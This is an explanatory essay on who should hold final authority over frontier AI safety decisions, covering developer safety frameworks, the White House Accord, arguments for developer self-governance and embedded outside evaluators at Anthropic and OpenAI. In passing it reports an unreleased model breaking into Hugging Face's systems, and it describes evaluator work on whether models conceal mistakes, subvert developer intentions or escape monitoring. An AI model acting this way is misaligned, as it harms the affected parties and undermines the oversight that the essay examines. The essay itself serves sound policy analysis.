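# Who should have the final say on AI safety decisions while outside oversight is still being built

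## Which safety decisions are at stake and who makes them now

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These companies are called developers or labs. Frontier models can help with dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, and they sometimes take actions that nobody asked for. Each developer therefore has to decide repeatedly whether the next step with a model is safe enough to take. In late 2026, developers still made nearly all of these decisions themselves.

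The dispute is over whether they should keep that power until outside overseers have shown they can handle it, or give up some of it sooner. Final authority here means the power to make a decision that no one else can block or reverse. Stop authority is the power to block, pause or reverse someone else's decision, and a veto is the power to block it beforehand.

### Six decisions and six powers

The term "safety decision" covers at least six choices. The earliest is whether to start or continue a large training run. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The next is whether to deploy the model internally, which lets employees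 use it for their own work. The public doesn't see this step, but at OpenAI it can give a model access to the company's code, its Slack messages and more of the internet than it had in training, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The decision to release a model outside the company gets most of the attention. Afterwards, the developer may have to decide whether to withdraw it. When something goes wrong, the developer must decide what to disclose and when, and, if it has paused work, when to restart. OpenAI faced the disclosure and restart decisions in July 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI halted some of its research computing. Help Net Security reported that the company then assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume.

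Some mistakes in these decisions are harder to repair than others. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose files other people have downloaded, and nobody can take back a disclosure. A model can also do harm before anyone considers releasing it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a rule that covers only releases would miss such cases.

An outsider can hold different powers over any of the six decisions. From weakest to strongest, these are to see what the developer is doing, advise, publish findings without the developer's permission, delay a decision, block it, and reverse it after it takes effect. This order is only rough, because an evaluator who can publish may embarrass a company into waiting without any formal right to delay it, and a board that can reverse a decision can do little with that power if nobody tells it what is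 happening.

The table shows who held each power at a typical American developer in late 2026. The entries are based on OpenAI's published rules, which name the office-holders, and on press reports about outside testers. "Management" means the chief executive or a delegate. Developers also have legal duties to report incidents.

| Decision | See | Advise | Publish | Delay | Block | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
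| Start or continue a large training run | Staff; board committee | Internal safety group | Developer | Management; research and safety teams after an alert | Management | Management; board |
| Internal deployment | Staff; board committee | Internal safety group | Developer | Management | Management | Management; board |
| Release | Staff; board committee; testers and agencies the developer invites | Internal safety group; invited testers | Developer; some testers | Management | Management | Management; board |
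| Withdrawal | Anyone sees how the model behaves; only the developer sees its internal records | Anyone | Anyone | Management | Management | Management; board |
| Disclosure of an incident | Developer; a victim who notices | Internal staff | Developer; the victim | Management | Management, unless the victim speaks first | Nobody |
| Restart after a pause | Staff; board committee | Internal safety group | Developer | Management | Management | Management; board |

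In the last three columns, the only check on management is the company's own board. The European Commission has powers over models on the EU market, but no American agency is responsible for approving releases. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of certain frontier models before release, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes that review as voluntary.

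Even outside evaluators' access to a model depends on terms that the developer sets. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio ended up with four. An independent evaluation often needs at least twenty, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Anthropic has gone further by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, but this was also the company's own choice.

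### How a safety framework leads to a release decision

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for when a model's abilities call for safeguards or a halt. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when the evaluation nonprofit METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Before a release, the developer usually tests what the model can do, compares the results with a threshold it wrote in advance, and adds safeguards if the model has crossed it. A named approver then decides whether to release the model.

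OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. One that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help is Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified the standard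 those safeguards must meet.

OpenAI staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that the score comes close to what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats even this score as a lower bound. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

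The advisory group has less power than its place in this process suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair, and can make decisions without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Final authority at OpenAI therefore lies with the board, and the chief executive's decision stands only if the board leaves it alone. Management also decides whether a release warrants outside testing, which then takes place if suitable testers are available. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

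The handling of Astra shows how much depends on the developer's own judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards it would need. It then released the model. OpenAI's framework reserves to the company the decisions it made here: where to set the threshold,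 when Astra had crossed it, and which safeguards were enough.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the strength of the staff behind the process. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The 2025 text covers the other five decisions less fully than release. It applies to important internal deployments and lets OpenAI choose to assess a model partway through training, but it contains no procedure for withdrawing a model, telling the public about an incident or restarting after a halt. OpenAI has since addressed some of these omissions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said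 that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before release.

The company has also given some of its staff limited authority to stop models. Safety, security and research teams receive alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries, and Help Net Security reported that OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A central control can then cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. These powers can stop a model quickly, and only OpenAI employees hold them.

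Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has taken the same approach using different terms. In version 2.2, which METR excerpted, a Capability Threshold marked the point at which Anthropic had to upgrade its protections, and Required Safeguards set the standard for the upgrade. One threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, June 2026) describes a policy built on capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approval and, in some cases, external review. In Wang's reading, the company still makes the decisions about escalation and deployment.

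Both frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law has started to make such promises binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The duty to comply lets the authorities hold a company to its framework, but the company still writes the framework and can promise less if it wants more freedom.

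### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the signatories commit to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the reports of both.

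Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

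In the table's terms, the Accord would let an outside auditor see and advise. Its four layers don't give the auditor a right to publish or the power to delay a release, and the board committee is tasked with making sure the company deals with problems but has no duty to halt anything. That is still more than some developers had promised before, and a board would find it awkward to ignore an auditor's written warning. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a shift in government policy away from the scrutiny that the June order had begun.

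### Who decides for now, and who decides in the end

A related dispute is over who controls a model's actions once a customer has deployed it. Wang argues that the organisation using the model, such as a bank or hospital, should have the final say on high-impact actions in its own operations, because it knows the context and is accountable for the result. A developer with that power would have what he calls "authority without consequence". He compared public frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada and found more support for shared responsibility than for control by developers alone, though the comparison does not test which arrangement works better. He still accepts strong developer control over frontier capability, because developers see the dangers of a new model first. His argument therefore leaves training and release decisions outside the customer's control,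 and does not settle how much of a check developers should face when making them.

Who should decide while outsiders are still earning trust is also a different question from who should decide in the long run. A long-run answer can assume institutions that do not exist yet, such as evaluators with proven methods and a regulator with enough expert staff, but an answer for the next few years has to rely on what exists now. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Developers have no settled science to rely on either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models, and finds that emerging safety practices often fit badly with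 established risk management.

Someone can consistently believe that developers should have the final say for now, because an untested public authority might block the wrong things, and that a public authority should have it eventually. It is just as consistent to believe that outsiders need a veto while nobody understands the models well, but that companies could be left to run the technology under ordinary rules once it matures.

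OpenAI's own proposals offer a long-run answer but leave open who decides in the meantime. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they think society should decide how far AI may go, and companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level. They do not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. The main yardstick they propose is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next stretch of a text. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity values with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

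The interim arrangement also affects what oversight can follow it. As long as developers decide which tests outsiders may run, and for how many days, they control much of the evidence needed to judge whether outsiders are ready for a larger role.

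## The case for leaving the final decision with the developer for now

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models and to let outside evaluators in. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Other executives answered that each company should handle safety itself. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Salesforce conference that "safety is an engineering problem" and that the country needs no new laws, according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg favours evaluators over slowdown for AI*. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to slow its own work when safety requires it, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

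The Trump administration also opposes binding rules. It cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until May 2026 and still co-chairs his council of science and technology advisers, said new regulation is unnecessary because developers are responsible for the safety of their products and liable when something goes wrong (Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*).

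Huang and Zuckerberg both want independent evaluators to look at the models, but they don't want new rules that would take the decision away from the company. Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks all have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, Meta is a developer, and Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in SpaceX and Facebook. Their arguments may still be right. This section presents the five main ones and fills in steps that the three men often skip in public.

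### The developer knows the model best

On 13 September, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models worried them, and to stop asking for anyone's permission. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

One argument for leaving the final decision with the developer is that whoever can judge best should decide. A sound decision about a model depends on details such as how it behaved during training, which safeguards failed in testing and what the engineers did about them. The developer's staff know these details, and outsiders mostly don't. An outsider with a veto and a few days' access would block some safe models and let some dangerous ones through.

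Developers' greater knowledge doesn't mean they should decide alone. A drug company knows its product better than any official does, but as Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, nobody lets drug makers be the only judges of whether their products are safe. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, Huang himself compared evaluators to financial auditors, who can do their job with less expertise than the company as long as they ask the right questions (The Tribune's *If you want safe AI make sure labs are in control*).

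A developer can also share what it knows and still make the final decision. Outsiders know little partly because developers give them little access, as when OpenAI gave SecureBio four days with Astra. Anyone who defends developer authority because developers know more has a reason to want them to open their records now, and the argument weakens as they do. The argument still has some force where knowledge is hard to write down. For example, an engineer may sense that a model has started behaving differently before any test confirms it.

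### The developer can act fastest

When a model starts attacking someone's network, an hour's delay can matter. Only the people who run the model can stop it within minutes, so they must be free to act without asking permission. OpenAI's central stop control would be of little use if staff had to call a regulator first.

Zuckerberg and Sacks apply a similar argument to releases. Zuckerberg has said that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk (Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*). Sacks told CBS News that China would race ahead if American companies paused (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A slow review could also finish after the model is out of date. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, told the Los Angeles Times that new generations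 of models now arrive weeks apart.

The argument works well for containment, which means stopping a model. But the need for an emergency shutdown doesn't justify letting the company decide alone, weeks later, to turn the model back on. A developer can keep the power to stop a model immediately while an outsider holds a separate power over releases and restarts.

The argument is weaker for releases. Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and Zuckerberg describes this as ordinary good practice. He could fairly answer that a delay at one company leaves its American rivals free to move ahead, whereas a rule would slow all of them. But how far outside review would set them back depends on how long it takes and how close foreign competitors are, and a short review might set them back very little. Robinson sees the short gap between models as a reason to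 worry about self-policing, which he called "no substitute for hard law".

### Outsiders have no agreed standard to apply

To use a veto well, an outsider needs a standard for telling an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. Without a standard, a veto only replaces the developer's judgement with someone else's, and there is no particular reason to expect better decisions. Supporters of this position argue that because no agreed standard exists, the veto should wait until one does.

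In a December 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky explained why the standard was missing. He noted that nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of events that could damage a reactor core. Drug trials measure health effects that researchers have defined in advance. AI risks are broader and vaguer. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an assessor would need to know which parts of the work the model makes easier, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and what would stop those people from getting the help or stealing the model. In 2024 nobody had a clearly dangerous model to study, a past incident to learn from or a proven safety programme to copy.

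Investigators now have real incidents to study, including the Hugging Face break-in, although that case is more informative about controlling AI agents than about weapons. Measurement still lags. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology listed measurement standards among the things outside testing needs before it can change how companies behave (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all (ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*).

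But if nobody can say what "safe enough" means, the developer has no standard either. Its decision is also a judgement call, and Newman and colleagues argue that companies must not make it alone. They want government, academia and civil society to help set risk thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty, and have proposed specific thresholds for eight kinds of risk.

An outsider could also start with the standard a developer has already published. Checking whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework takes access and patience, but much less scientific agreement than judging whether a model is safe. This narrower check would still catch a company that ignores its own rules. Defenders of developer authority can reply that somebody has to make the hard calls in the meantime and that the developer at least knows the model, but then they are relying on the argument from knowledge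 again.

### A premature rule could lock in a mistake

Karnofsky's 2024 article mainly describes a dilemma. Premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and get in the way of progress. But waiting for research to mature could take decades, during which people might have to live with high levels of risk.

Karnofsky suggested that companies develop safety rules the way they develop software, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and continuing to revise it. His main example was the if-then commitment, in which a company promises to take certain precautions if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Google DeepMind had published a framework of this kind earlier that year and called it exploratory. Karnofsky asked critics to worry less about the lack of rigour in these documents and more about how often companies revised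 them and whether they resolved the questions they had left open.

One argument for leaving the final decision with developers is that early safety rules will contain mistakes. A company can correct its own rule in weeks, while a legislature may need years, and firms that have spent money complying with a bad law may want to keep it. On this view, rules should stay with the companies until experience has exposed the worst errors. In July 2026, Huang urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised, and suggested that some companies wanted regulations that would favour them (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026)). Sacks made the same charge more bluntly, warning of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit.

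Companies have since done much of what Karnofsky hoped for, including revising their frameworks, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. But the same freedom lets a company weaken its rules quickly, and OpenAI's framework already allows this when a rival is less careful.

Karnofsky's article also supports only part of the case for developer authority. He was equally sceptical of delaying regulation while development continued without restriction and of delaying development until risk management was mature. He wanted policymakers to encourage companies to revise their practices quickly and often. A law can do this without prescribing technical details, by requiring a company to have a framework, follow it and explain every change. California already requires the first two.

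Trial and error also works only when people can survive and correct the errors. Karnofsky accepted that solid evidence about some dangers might not exist until there were models that clearly posed them, and that the risk could already be significant by then. A company can learn from complaints that its model gives clumsy legal advice, but it can't safely release a model to find out whether the model helps people make a biological weapon.

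### One party should carry the whole responsibility

Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop asking for, among other things, an approval process that "supersedes product liability", the legal duty to pay for harm that a defective product causes. He worried that official approval would let companies escape that duty.

People take more care when they know they alone will answer for the result. If a regulator approves a release and the model then causes a disaster, the company can point to the regulator's review, the regulator can say it relied on the company's data, and the victims may struggle to hold either to account. If the developer decides alone, courts, customers and investors know whom to blame. Huang argued to the journalist Ezra Klein that existing laws are enough if the authorities apply them, and that a lab whose dangerous model escaped would face enormous civil and perhaps criminal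 liability (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026)).

This is probably the best of the five arguments, because it would still apply if outsiders knew as much as the developer and had a good standard to use.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is a reason to avoid regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that somebody still has to pass new laws for AI or work out how the current ones apply. Legislators can also keep both liability and regulation by stating in law that official approval is no defence in court. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that strict EU liability rules start on 9 December, and they will apply alongside the European Commission's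 existing regulatory powers.

Liability also comes too late for harm that OpenAI's framework defines as severe. No court can reverse thousands of deaths, and few companies could pay full damages. Victims can sue only over harm they can trace to a model, which is difficult when the developer holds the records and decides what to disclose.

### The company that gains from a release judges its own case

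None of the five arguments addresses the developer's conflict of interest. Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer himself, has compared the present arrangement to "grading your own homework", according to The Tribune.

An example with invented figures shows how the conflict works. Suppose that a release would earn the developer $10 billion and benefit nobody else. The model might also cause a disaster costing $400 billion. The developer would bear $50 billion of that through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining $350 billion. The expected value of the release is $10 billion minus the product of the disaster's cost and its probability.

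| Chance of disaster | Expected value for the developer | Expected value for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$9.5 billion | +$6 billion |
| 5% | +$7.5 billion | −$10 billion |
| 25% | −$2.5 billion | −$90 billion |

The developer gains from the release as long as the chance of disaster is below 20%, because 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion. For everyone together, the release is worth it only below 2.5%. The developer's threshold is eight times higher because it bears only an eighth of the harm. If the risk is between those two figures, a developer that estimates it correctly and follows its own financial interest will release a model that it should hold back, even if it is neither reckless nor dishonest.

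Zuckerberg and Sacks can reply that liability and customers already push companies towards safety, and the example supports them up to a point. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, saving the developer $2 billion in expected losses. If the month costs $1 billion in sales, the developer will wait, much as Meta did with Muse. But if a rival would use the month to win customers from the developer, and waiting would therefore cost $3 billion, the developer will release now, even though testing would have prevented a total of $16 billion in expected harm.

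Klein raised this kind of pressure with Huang, citing a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI labs who said competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang rejected the premise and said nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. He is right that a company can always choose not to launch, but the letter is about how much it would lose by doing so. Huang also estimated that most labs put about 80% of their effort into capability, whereas Nvidia puts about 80% into verification. He expects the labs' balance to flip. If his rough figure is correct, market forces had not yet produced as much testing as he thinks sensible.

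The example leaves out two things that favour developers. Users also benefit from a good model, so a release can be worth more than the company earns from it. And an outsider can have the opposite bias. An official who gets the blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful model may block a release even at a 1% risk, when releasing the model would leave everyone together $6 billion better off. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to give an outsider a check on the developer, but a weaker reason to let the outsider decide alone.

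### When they would give up authority

Huang has named the clearest limits on leaving the decision with developers. At the All-In Summit, he told developers to slow down or stop if they believe they have lost control of their own company (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He went further with Klein, saying that if the labs really had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". Sacks told CBS News that developers who cannot make their products safe should step aside for people who can. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said that alignment could become the limiting factor in how far Meta scales up its models (The Tribune, *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*).

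All of these conditions are about the developer failing or not being ready, and none of the three men says who outside the company would determine that. Huang's test for a pause depends on what the company itself believes. Sacks does not say the people who take over should be public officials, and he may well mean other developers.

In these statements, Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks name nothing that an evaluator or regulator could do to earn the final say. Zuckerberg wants a larger and more diverse group of evaluators but does not say what powers it should have. Sacks told Amodei and Altman that slowing down voluntarily would earn them goodwill for a later conversation about regulation, which commits him to very little. Huang and Sacks both say no new rules are needed, so their position has no obvious end date.

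Most of these arguments weaken as outside oversight improves. The argument from knowledge becomes much weaker once outsiders have full access to a model's records and the skill to use them. The argument from speed stops applying to releases when a review can finish on the developer's own timetable, though it will always apply to emergency shutdowns. The worry about standards and premature rules should fade as frameworks settle and testing methods improve. The argument for undivided responsibility does not weaken in this way, because it applies to a competent regulator as much as to an incompetent one. Someone who relies mainly on that argument has no reason ever to hand over the decision unless the law keeps a developer fully liable after an outsider has approved its model.

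## Evaluators inside the company who can publish but not stop

A major argument for leaving decisions with developers is that outsiders know little about the models. To change that, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown (recounted in *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026). Sam Altman promised on 12 September that evaluators at OpenAI would also get "employee-like access". Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

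Outside evaluators had mostly tested models that a company gave them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of a model that confirm or add to the evidence for a company's safety claims. An embedded evaluator can also study the company itself by reading internal records, asking engineers what went wrong in a training run, and comparing what the company tells the public with what its staff tell each other.

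The evaluator has no power over the decision. If METR, the evaluation nonprofit, concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view and Anthropic could still release the model. That is why even Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who want companies to keep the decision, could accept embedded evaluators.

### The negotiations over editorial control

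Anthropic and OpenAI bargained for much more control than their public statements suggested. Reuters reported, in a story The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One said the proposals included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators on those teams from working at another developer at the same time.

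The fear is reasonable, but it is hard to protect the secrets without also hiding the risks. A company's method for training a model to reason may be valuable to competitors and may also be why the model has learned to conceal its mistakes. Someone familiar with earlier dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic replied that Reuters had not described all of its discussions accurately. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For firms new to the work, it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

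OpenAI's answer leaves room for a good deal of control, because a company that decides which facts are confidential can shape a report without approving its text. Reuters had seen a contract, of a kind developers already use with some evaluators, that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. METR had worked on similar terms earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

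Evaluators also made demands. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that developers be open about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

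Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement is weaker than the right to private interviews that METR had proposed, because an employee may still worry about who else is listening.

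Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits to METR. A shorter Reuters report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists these as material Anthropic may redact, and mentions only "certain model architecture details". The difference matters because an evaluator who can see a design but not describe it can still use it to reach a conclusion. The exclusion of privileged material could matter most after an accident, because lawyers often direct a company's internal investigation and METR may therefore be unable to see some of the frankest accounts of what went wrong.

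Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Suppose METR traced a failure to a feature of a model's architecture and Anthropic removed the description. METR could still publish that the design caused the failure and that readers should know how. Readers would know about the dispute but couldn't judge who was right. In a statement carried by NDTV, METR said its report will describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

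These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval; redactions that the evaluator can dispute in public | Nobody named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, the company's published assessment of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic has said that its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

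Anthropic decides when an evaluator moves to a higher tier. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to speak after the current review, which gives SecureBio an obvious reason to go easy on the company. But METR's history suggests that criticism does not necessarily keep an evaluator from advancing. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR the highest tier.

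### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce examines how developers test their models, and Goodfire analyses the computations inside models. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation's access depends on its particular job. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

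Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims. OpenAI claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo gets some unreleased models, saved versions from partway through training, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

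METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depends on agreement over its scope.

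Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in a model's training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

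Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. The blogger thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

*OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, an early UA.News report on the Apollo deal, said that OpenAI could limit the evidence Apollo makes public. Apollo's own announcement specifies that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI therefore has no right to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but redactions could leave readers with little reason to believe it.

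Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored an alarm, Apollo would need something like a log entry or OpenAI's confirmation. The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of a public report, but OpenAI has the most reason to withhold confirmation of the most damaging remarks. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its findings.

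Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said staff help evaluators find their blind spots. An approved list is likely to leave out employees whose worries OpenAI hasn't anticipated.

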